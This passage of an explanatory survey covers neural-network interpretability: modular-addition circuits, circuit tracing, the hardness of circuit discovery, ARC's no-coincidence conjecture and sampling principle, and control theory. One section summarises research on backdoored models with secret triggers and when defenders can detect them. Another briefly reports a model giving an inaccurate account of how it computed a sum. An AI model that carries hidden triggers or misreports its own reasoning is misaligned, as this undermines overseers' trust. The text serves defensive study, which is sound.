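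Yip and colleagues applied the same test to the neurons that double the angle. Using the weights alone, without trying every input, they proved that the sum over the neurons differs from the integral by at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. When they tried every input, the actual difference was only 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something real about the network. But they could not efficiently describe how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel, so they have explained why the network's scores are roughly right but not why they are so accurate.

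The gap does not matter in practice for a network this small, because a computer can try all 3,481 pairs in a moment. That gives a guarantee covering every pair without any explanation of the network. Engineers can also prove some properties of larger networks without explaining them. A short proof would be valuable for a language model, because nobody can try every input to one.

### Looking for the wrong pattern

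Networks can also learn to multiply on a clock face. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network converts multiplication into addition, as a slide rule does. Such networks had seemed harder to explain because the usual analysis showed a mixture of nearly all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. The paper attributes that mixture to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies remain.

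On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders 2 and 4 when divided by 7. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents and get 3⁶, which is 1, the same remainder that 8 leaves. After the conversion, the network can add the exponents on a circle as before.

Researchers had looked at these weights for years without seeing the pattern, so their failure to find a readable explanation was only weak evidence that none existed. The patterns also vary between networks that do the same job. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found a few frequencies in one-layer transformers, every possible frequency in a simpler type of network, and different circuits when they changed the training settings.

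### Large language models

A language model that has learned arithmetic from text may not have a single algorithm for it. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) studied addition in Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. Sun measured how much each of the model's 79,000 internal connections mattered for 64 kinds of problem, which differed in how many digits each number had. The results fell into about five groups, so the model relied on different connections when, for instance, the longer number came second. Swapping the long and short numbers also changed its accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. An explanation of how this model adds would have to describe several overlapping methods and when the model uses each.

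Anthropic's *circuit tracing*, published in March 2025, is the best-known attempt to explain a deployed model. Its researchers trained a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons, using about 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of the features that led to the next word. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features produced an estimate of about 92, another used the 6 and 9 to give a last digit of 5, and the two together gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

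The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small part of the model's computation, and a person could need hours to interpret the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph also explains only one response and does not show what the model will do with other prompts.

In November 2025, OpenAI tried training models that would be easier to explain. Its researchers forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and looked for the circuits behind simple tasks in computer code. One circuit, which closes a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, was small enough to describe completely. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation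 as ordinary ones, and the researchers had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

Another way to explain a large model is to explain a small one and show that the large one works the same way. Sun and Toneva devised a test for this that does not require knowing the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether the model's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than that of the other model. They tried the test on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within two families of models, but 0.13 between them. One family included models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights, so a researcher could study the smaller model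 to learn how the larger one does this task.

The method is harder to apply to a language model's main task, predicting the next word of any text. Sun and Toneva point out that nobody can write down a plausible algorithm for this task and then look for it in the network, and that a search for the task's circuit may return the whole model.

No one claims to have a complete explanation of a large language model, and researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for complete explanations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it was moving away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards partial methods that help with specific safety problems. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, argued the same month that full understanding was still worth pursuing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude from their survey that most work so far addresses only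 parts of that goal.

### Which circuits can be found efficiently

Some of the difficulty of explaining trained networks may be unavoidable. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how much computation it takes to find various kinds of circuit in simple layered networks, which are also a component of transformers.

Suppose we want a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete, so no method is fast for every network unless P equals NP. Checking a proposed circuit is easy, because we can run it on that input. If the circuit must agree with the network on *every* input, even checking it is hard in general, because we have to prove that no input makes the two disagree.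 Deciding whether such a circuit exists then belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

They obtained similar results for other questions, such as which few neurons would change the output if removed. These problems remain unmanageable even if researchers either consider only shallow networks or accept a circuit close to the smallest possible size.

Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. A program can easily find neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and not to another. It can also easily find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the behaviour on a given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal makes it fail. The program lists the neurons in any order and tests whether the first half alone produces the behaviour. If it does, the program tries fewer neurons from the start of the list, and if not, it tries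 more. It halves the range each time until it finds a point where the circuit works with a certain neuron and fails without it. Such a point exists because the behaviour is present with all the neurons and absent when all are removed. For a million neurons, the search takes about 20 tests.

The other neurons in that circuit may be irrelevant. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that the fast, popular automated methods mostly find circuits of this kind. That would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts and stop matching the network on new inputs.

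### Several explanations for one network

Even a small circuit that works on every input may not be the only one that does. In a 2025 study cited by Sun and Toneva, Maxime Méloux and colleagues examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that several algorithms could describe the same circuit.

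A toy network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, is a good illustration, although they use it to make a different point. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- Part 1 copies *y*.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy *x*.
- Parts 4 and 5 both give 1 if *x* and *y* differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always gives 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the output always equals *y*.

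Part 1 is a circuit that produces this behaviour on its own. Parts 2 and 4 together form another, because *x*, combined with whether *x* and *y* differ, determines *y*. The network can therefore be explained as copying *y* or as deducing it from a comparison. Both explanations are correct for every input, and neither circuit contains an unnecessary part.

Both explanations predict the output perfectly, but they fail when someone modifies the network. Part 4 plays no role in the first explanation, yet removing it changes the output to *x*. Part 1 plays no role in the second, yet the output is always 0 without it. An engineer who wants to repair or control a network by changing its parts therefore needs more than a circuit that reproduces its behaviour.

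### Circuits with certificates

Two papers from February 2026 address these problems by proving particular facts about the circuits they find. Hadad and colleagues deal with circuits that match the network on the test examples but not on slightly different ones. Their program tries to prove that the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance δ of the network's output for *every* input within a distance ε of an example. It joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then runs an existing verification program on the result. Circuits found by sampling failed this test even for tiny changes to the input.

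They also define stricter standards than quasi-minimality. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single part makes it fail. In the toy network, parts 1, 2 and 3 form such a circuit, even though removing parts 2 and 3 together does no harm. Stricter standards require more tests, and each test is a verification problem that may be slow to solve. The experiments used standard image-recognition networks from verification research, which are far smaller than today's large language models.

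The circuit that researchers find can depend on the examples they use. When they look for a circuit that recognises crocodiles, for instance, a slightly different set of crocodile pictures may yield a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that deletes most of the pictures at random, finds a circuit from the rest, and repeats this many times. It keeps a neuron only if a large majority of the runs include it.

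Suppose each run deletes each picture independently with probability 0.9, and a neuron must appear in more than 95% of runs. If someone changes five of the original pictures, a run has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of deleting all five, and the change cannot affect that run. The change can therefore affect at most 41% of runs, so the neuron still appears in more than half. Because the number of runs is limited in practice, the guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence.

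This method worked on three image networks and on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each network had between about 25 million and 124 million weights. The circuits had up to 80% fewer components than those from the usual methods, and some were much more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture. But the certificate concerns only the procedure for choosing neurons, so it would hold even if the procedure consistently picked the wrong ones. Neither paper certifies the second stage of an explanation, in which a person states what algorithm the circuit carries out.

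### Why the worst case may not apply

The intractability results concern all possible networks. To prove them, theorists construct networks whose circuits encode hard logic puzzles. Training may never produce networks like these. Trained networks might have structure that a search can exploit, as industrial circuits do.

The modular-addition network uses only five of the 56 available frequencies. Nanda and colleagues noticed a pattern, guessed a formula and checked it. They did not solve any of the hard search problems, and they did not have to show that their circuit was the smallest.

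Researchers are still working out why training produces this structure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a lottery in which the random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single neuron on the task does not always lead to a single frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that training need not find waves just because they can represent modular addition, and that earlier work had not fully explained why it does. Since this is unclear even for one of the simplest tasks researchers study, nobody can yet say what structure to expect in a language model.

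Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have an internal structure that makes circuits easy to find. But they say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often give unreliable results. This unreliability is a reason for caution, though it may reflect weaknesses in the methods, as it did with multiplication. They recommend that researchers identify any helpful structure and design search methods around it. Until someone does so for large models, we don't know whether their behaviour has a findable explanation.

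## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

Some researchers expect trained networks to have explanations because of a belief, held by many mathematicians, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, used this principle to explain why mathematicians widely believe that π is a normal number, which means roughly that every digit appears in it equally often, although nobody has proved it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

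An explanation need not be a proof. As we count up through the odd primes, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Up to 25, for example, there are five of the first kind and three of the second. Roughly, the two kinds balance only if we also count the squares of odd primes, which all leave remainder 1. This makes the bias understandable, although a full proof needs assumptions even stronger than the Riemann hypothesis.

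### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture. The centre, ARC for short, is a non-profit organisation that does theoretical research on making AI safe. Its conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are logic circuits in which different inputs to a gate always give different outputs. Let *C* be a reversible circuit that turns 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. The circuit has property *P* if no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, the verifier, which takes a circuit *C* and a string of bits π, the advice, and meets two conditions:

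- For every *C* that has *P*, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

Suppose *n* is 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, because the other 20 bits are free and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the probability of getting none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

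Even this does not rule out luck, because there are far more than 10⁴⁴⁵ circuits. ARC suggests drawing a random circuit with *n*² layers of *n* gates, in which each gate has three inputs and three outputs and is one of 40,320 reversible types. With *n* = 20, there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, while the probability of *P* falls to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so none of them should have *P* by luck.

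But circuits with *P* do exist. One flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. This structure explains why the circuit has *P*. ARC proposes that every circuit with *P* has some such structure, that a short string can describe it, and that a single algorithm can check all these descriptions.

ARC first considered circuits with one output that is always 1, but a verifier could test for this without advice by trying a few random inputs. This test doesn't work for *P* when *n* is large. With *n* = 100, a typical circuit violates the condition on only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the relevant inputs.

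The verifier has to accept some circuits that lack *P*. A circuit might leave its first ten bits unchanged and scramble the other 20. Among inputs that end in ten zeros, only ten bits then matter, which gives 1,024 cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of violating *P*. Such a circuit therefore has *P* by luck about 37% of the time. Once we know the first ten bits are idle, *P* is no longer an outrageous coincidence, and there may be no further reason why one of these circuits has it and another does not. The advice is therefore weaker than a certificate, because it only has to show that *P* is plausible.

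### Why the conjecture does not ask for 100%

If the 99% were replaced with all circuits that lack *P*, the verifier would never make a mistake, and the advice would be a certificate for *P*. NP would then equal coNP, because *P* is as hard to decide as any question in coNP.

This is because any ordinary circuit with *n* switches and a warning lamp can be converted into a reversible circuit whose input consists of three blocks of *n* bits, *x*, *y* and *z*. The reversible circuit uses *x* as a setting of the switches. If that setting lights the lamp, the circuit leaves all three blocks unchanged. Otherwise, it flips every bit of *z*. When the input ends in *n* zeros, *z* is all zeros, so the output ends in *n* zeros exactly when the lamp lights. The reversible circuit therefore has *P* if and only if the lamp stays dark on every setting. (A footnote in ARC's post states that *P* holds when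 the original circuit is satisfiable, meaning that some setting lights the lamp. It should say "unsatisfiable".) Conversely, if NP equals coNP, then *P* has certificates, and the program that checks them is a perfect verifier.

Since NP and coNP probably differ, there is probably no perfect verifier. ARC asks for much less: the verifier only has to recognise that a typical random circuit has no relevant structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines how far the figure could rise above 99%. Its method translates each circuit into another and applies the verifier to both. A circuit with *P* always has it after translation, and a circuit that the verifier wrongly accepts still lacks it, so the second test may catch the mistake. If every round catches at least a fixed share of the remaining mistakes, repeated rounds can bring the figure as close to 100% as desired,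 though each round makes the verifier slower. That assumption has not been proved.

That post leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, but points out that a disproof would also show that NP differs from coNP, which nobody knows how to do. ARC thinks the standard axioms of mathematics probably cannot prove the conjecture even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* by pure chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

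The conjecture concerns random logic circuits. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a version closer to neural networks. They calculate that a very wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs if the function each neuron applies to its summed input averages zero when that sum is normally distributed. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative sums with zero, does not meet this condition, and it makes the outputs more alike with each layer.

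In Dunbar and Aaronson's version, a network has the rare property if none of the 2ⁿ inputs made up of 1s and −1s gives an output whose *n* numbers are all negative. Under this definition, about 37% of random networks would have the property by luck, because each input has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. A verifier could not accept all of these networks and still reject 99% of networks. Considering only half of the output numbers would fix this. Dunbar and Aaronson take no view on whether their conjecture is true. They argue that if ARC's original conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find some inside AI models.

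### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center also needs a way to tell whether an explanation is complete. Its paper *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring how surprising a fact remains once we have the explanation. An event of probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so correctly guessing a fair coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The total for an explanation is the surprise in the explanation itself, meaning everything in it that happened to work out, plus the surprise left in the fact once we know the explanation.

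ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. Its top and bottom halves receive the same eight inputs. Each half is a tree of seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate combines the two results.

| Facts noticed so far | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
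| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half has an OR in the same place in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so each contributes one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, which lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits to describe and hardly reduces the surprise at first. Adding the seven matched pairs of gates completes the explanation. "Not (*x* and *y*)" means the same as "(not *x*) or (not *y*)", so the matched pairs make the bottom half of the circuit output the opposite of the top half. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

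The designer had chosen the top half at random and made the bottom half its opposite, which accounts for all 23 bits. ARC's rule is that if the total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that went into a system, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By this standard, a list of facts is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised them, unless a shorter explanation exists.

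A proof is the best explanation here, but ARC does not require one. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues had to assume the worst about the irregular values in a network's weights. A *heuristic explanation* instead treats such values as having no pattern unless someone has found one, just as mathematicians treat the digits of π as random. ARC's heuristic explanation of one of the same networks gave estimates much closer to its true accuracy than the proofs did. But a pattern discovered later can overturn such an estimate, so a heuristic explanation is not a universal guarantee.

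### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a more practical test of whether knowledge of a network's structure can replace running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so someone running the system on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately from a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs in all.

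A million runs give only a rough estimate of a one-in-a-million chance, but a hundred million for each condition would reduce the error to about 10% and still be manageable. The calculation relies heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and three million runs might show only a handful of cases. Establishing that the conditions are independent requires examining how the network works.

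The *matching sampling principle* generalises this. Let *M* be a kind of network, θ its weights and ε a tolerance. Averaging 1/ε² random runs estimates the network's average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every *M* has an estimator that does at least as well in the same time, up to a constant factor. For any weights θ, the estimator is given an explanation π, at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ, and it must work for every ε.

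If the claim that every surprising behaviour has an explanation is taken literally, the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore divides the input into two parts, *c* and *x*. The estimator receives a random *c* and must estimate the average output over all *x*. Its error, averaged over *c*, only has to match that of sampling. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every *c*.

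The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, its estimates must not depend on unexamined cases resembling examined ones. Suppose a network has 20 input bits and outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts from an expected average of 0, with no information about the network's structure, adds only the 100 known cases out of 1,048,576 and estimates about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, the estimator needs an explanation of why to estimate the average correctly.

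The principle is easiest to believe when the reason for a surprising average is simple. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each condition holds for 1/4 of inputs, so someone who treats them as independent expects the circuit to output 1 for 1/16 of inputs. The correct fraction is 1/8, and the explanation is simply that *x*₂ appears in both conditions. But the principle also covers far harder cases. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, note a bold consequence, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

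### Explanations that exist, can be found or can be read

The principle in this form states only that a suitable explanation exists, which would not help an engineer who could not find it. ARC therefore also conjectures a version called "train and explain", in which every training program has a corresponding explaining program that takes about as long to run, tracks the training and builds up the explanation as the weights change. If this is right, engineers could find explanations for trained networks, and training and explaining a network would together take roughly twice as much computation as training alone.

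ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations, which it thinks could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. It therefore wants an algorithm that can use an explanation to answer precise questions, such as how often the network will do something dangerous. This differs from the search for circuits that people can understand, because an engineer could learn that a failure has a probability of 10⁻¹² without knowing why.

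The evidence that explanations exist is stronger than the evidence that they can be found. Mathematicians have long found reasons for striking coincidences, which supports the idea that reasons exist. But the no-coincidence conjecture does not guarantee that anyone can find the advice, and ARC acknowledges that the advice for a successful verifier might not even describe the circuit's structure. "Train and explain" needs separate evidence, which so far comes mainly from untrained networks.

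### Results for random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) found mechanistic methods that match sampling on several mathematical problems with random data. One of these problems is estimating how many settings of the variables satisfy a random logical formula, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers along with related problems.

In 2026 Wu and colleagues obtained the main result so far, for wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. They estimate a network's average output by calculating how the distribution of its inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8, and its two inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the neuron replaces negative sums with zero,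 its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

In later layers the inputs to a neuron are no longer independent, because they all depend on the same earlier neurons, and their distribution is no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues therefore track *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones describe how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher orders describe departures from the normal distribution. In a network *n* neurons wide, tracking cumulants up to order *K* makes the squared error shrink in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor of about *n*. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions, but in experiments the method also works with the usual functions.

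In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers (those between the input and the output), the best methods needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling to reach the same error. With four hidden layers, they needed about a tenth to a hundredth as much. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they included fourth-order cumulants. They also often take longer to run than sampling, because the researchers have not optimised the programs for real hardware.

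The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs. With that much arithmetic, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

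AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, notes that these methods break down as networks get deeper. It held a contest with ARC to improve them. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second round, which closed to entries in October 2026, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

### How far this is from trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares these results to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network has random weights before training. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, but ARC does not yet have a way to do this. In a random network, the low-order cumulants capture nearly everything, but training can make particular higher-order ones important, and an estimator needs a way to identify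 them.

Tests on small trained language models provide some evidence. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC describes comparing several ways to estimate the chance of a rare output. Methods that used the model's internals did better than plain sampling, but the most accurate of them were still a form of sampling, because they used the internals to choose unusual inputs to run.

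The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain some tiny trained networks completely. Its *AlgZoo* describes networks that read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest network it analyses has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller of the two. With ideal weights, its two neurons would compute *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁, replacing whichever is negative with zero. The trained weights come close, but for some inputs the network counts the two numbers unequally, by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, plausibly as much as training put in.

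ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 weights that takes three numbers as input. It has not managed to explain one with 432 weights that takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used the same idea to design a 99% accurate network by hand, but they couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their design, or estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does. ARC says doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

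The gap between these networks and large language models is enormous. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) admits that the center's researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it in an estimate, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Chance in the weights

Some facts about a network may have no reason beyond chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but the true share is 49%. That gap is too large to be luck if all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs matter, but it could be luck if the circuit ignores 90 of the bits and 502 of the 1,024 combinations of the other ten happen to give 1. The explanation can then identify which bits matter, and the estimator has to check the 1,024 cases one by one.

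ARC accepts that some behaviour may be accidental, so its principle requires only that estimators match sampling. If there is time to check only 512 of the 1,024 cases, knowing the structure is only slightly better than sampling. Estimators might therefore gain little on a large network whose behaviour depended on many accidents. ARC expects them to do much better on trained networks, because training selects for structure, but it has not shown this.

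Training can also select weights that produce unusual behaviour by chance. A program might try many random settings of the weights and keep the one with the most extreme average output. Anyone who watched the search would know the result was unusual. But someone explaining the behaviour could only assert this, and the finished weights might contain nothing that would let a reader check it with little computation.

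### Explanations that a builder can hide

Most cryptographers believe that a builder can disguise a program so well that nobody else can feasibly learn more by examining the finished version than by running it. The builder would then have an explanation of the program's behaviour that nobody else could find. ARC concedes that, in the worst case, studying a network's finished weights would be hopeless against such a disguise. This is another reason it wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. That could protect a company that trains its own network, but a customer who receives only the finished weights could not use this method.

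In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center studied when a defender can detect hidden behaviour without having seen it occur. An attacker changes what a function does on one secret input, the trigger, and leaves it the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and must judge whether the input is a trigger. Defence is possible in some cases because the trigger is random and the attacker cannot choose it.

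A proof shows that the defender can succeed efficiently with any kind of function that a program can efficiently learn from examples. The defender runs the suspicious function on random inputs, which almost never include the trigger, and learns clean copies from the results. If the copies disagree with the original on the input being checked, that input is suspect.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input and gives the answer at the end of the path. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, the endpoints that are each reached by fewer than one input in a million together receive fewer than one input in a thousand. An input that reaches one of them is therefore suspicious, and the defender can identify it from the length of its path without learning the tree.

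However, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defence exists for logic circuits in general if circuits can be disguised in the way cryptographers believe is possible. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so a defence for them will have to rely on particular features of trained networks or of the training itself.

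## Controlling a system without a full account of it

An engineer who cannot explain a system may still be able to *control* it, which means keeping its behaviour within chosen limits by acting on its inputs or settings. A rider can steer a horse without knowing how its nerves work. How much the engineer needs to know depends on the task, and many tasks require much less than a full account of the mechanism.

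### Feedback

*Feedback* means measuring what a system is doing and choosing the next action based on the measurement. A thermostat does this. Its designer must know that the heater warms the room and is strong enough for the coldest weather, but doesn't need to know the heater's exact power or the room's exact rate of heat loss. The same thermostat therefore works in many rooms.

Suppose *x* is the deviation of some quantity from its target, and each step multiplies it by a number *a*. The engineer knows only that *a* lies between 1 and 2. If the controller measures *x* and subtracts 1.5*x* at each step, the new deviation is (*a* − 1.5)*x*, which is at most half the size of the old one whatever *a* is. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of it remains. Without feedback, the engineer would have to plan every action in advance, and with *a* = 2 an unnoticed starting error of 0.001 would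 grow to about 1 in the same ten steps.

The engineer still needs some knowledge of the system. If *a* is really 3, the same rule leaves 1.5*x* and the deviation grows. If the engineer has the direction wrong, so that the controller adds 1.5*x*, the deviation grows faster than it would with no controller.

### Controllability

Feedback can correct only what the inputs can affect. For linear systems, engineers have an exact test of this. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the inputs:

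*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*).

Here *x* is a list of *n* state variables, *u* is the input, and *A* and *B* are tables of fixed numbers. The system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other. Starting from zero, the system can reach only multiples of *B* in one step. A second step adds multiples of *AB*, a third adds multiples of *A*²*B*, and after *n* steps no new directions appear. The system is therefore controllable exactly when *B*, *AB*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* include *n* independent directions, which means that the matrix made from them has rank *n*.

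Suppose one device heats or cools two rooms by the same amount, and each room keeps 90% of its difference from the outside temperature from one hour to the next. Then *B* is (1, 1) and *AB* is (0.9, 0.9), which points in the same direction. The rank is 1, and no sequence of inputs can make one room warmer than the other if they start equal. If the second room is leakier and keeps only 80%, *AB* is (0.9, 0.8) and the rank is 2. If both rooms start at the outside temperature, an operator can then heat both by 10 degrees and cool both by 8 an hour later, which leaves the first room 1 degree above the outside temperature and the second exactly at it.

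The test doesn't show whether the device is strong enough to do this. It also requires the numbers in *A* and *B*, so an engineer without a model cannot apply it.

### Recorded data in place of a model

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues proved in *A note on persistency of excitation* (2005) that a recording of a linear system's behaviour can replace the parameters of a model. Engineers can add or scale the recorded behaviours to get others the system could produce, and if the recording is varied enough, they can get all of them this way.

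In a simple example, a system's next state is twice its present state plus the input. An engineer who doesn't know this rule has recorded that an input of 1 took the system from state 1 to state 3, and that an input of 0 took it from state 3 to state 6. The engineer needs the input that takes the system from state 1 to state 0. Subtracting twice the first observation from the second gives a state of 3 − 2 = 1, an input of 0 − 2 = −2 and a next state of 6 − 6 = 0. The engineer has therefore found the required input, −2, without working out the rule.

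The general result is Willems' fundamental lemma. A recording of the inputs and outputs of a controllable linear system with *n* state variables can be cut into overlapping windows of length *L*. If the input was *persistently exciting* of order *L* + *n*, every input-output sequence of length *L* that the system can produce is a weighted sum of those windows. An input is persistently exciting of order *k* if no single linear relation holds among every *k* successive values throughout the recording. A constant input fails for any order above 1, because each value equals the one before.

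Willems and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the input has to vary in this way over stretches longer than the windows. The amount of data needed can still be small. For a system with one input, one output and two state variables, their formula gives a minimum of nine exact measurements to recover the system's laws.

The assumptions are strong. The system must be linear and controllable, its rules must not change over time, and the engineer must get an upper limit on *n* from outside the recording. The data must also be exact, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Data-Driven Modeling and Control* (2020) presents the lemma as a result for noise-free recordings. With noisy measurements, weighted sums of windows can include behaviours that the real system cannot produce.

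*On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (Yu, Talebi and colleagues, 2021) showed how to weaken the conditions on controllability and the input. A controller that plans ahead using recorded data can therefore match one that uses a model, even for uncontrollable systems. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes later extensions to wider classes of systems.

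A good enough recording of a system is a kind of model, since it determines everything the system can do, but it does not explain the behaviour from the mechanism. An engineer may be able to control an electric motor using nine measurements from it, without learning anything from them about its coils or magnets.

### Controlling chaos

Chaotic systems are nonlinear, and nobody can predict their paths for long. Yet engineers have for years used ordinary linear methods to control systems capable of chaos, as Vincent (2001) points out. They suppressed the chaos along with every other unwanted motion.

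*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) proposes a method for controlling a chaotic system by making use of its chaos. The system's path repeatedly approaches and leaves unstable cycles, of which there are usually infinitely many. An operator selects one of these cycles and keeps the system on it with small adjustments to a single setting.

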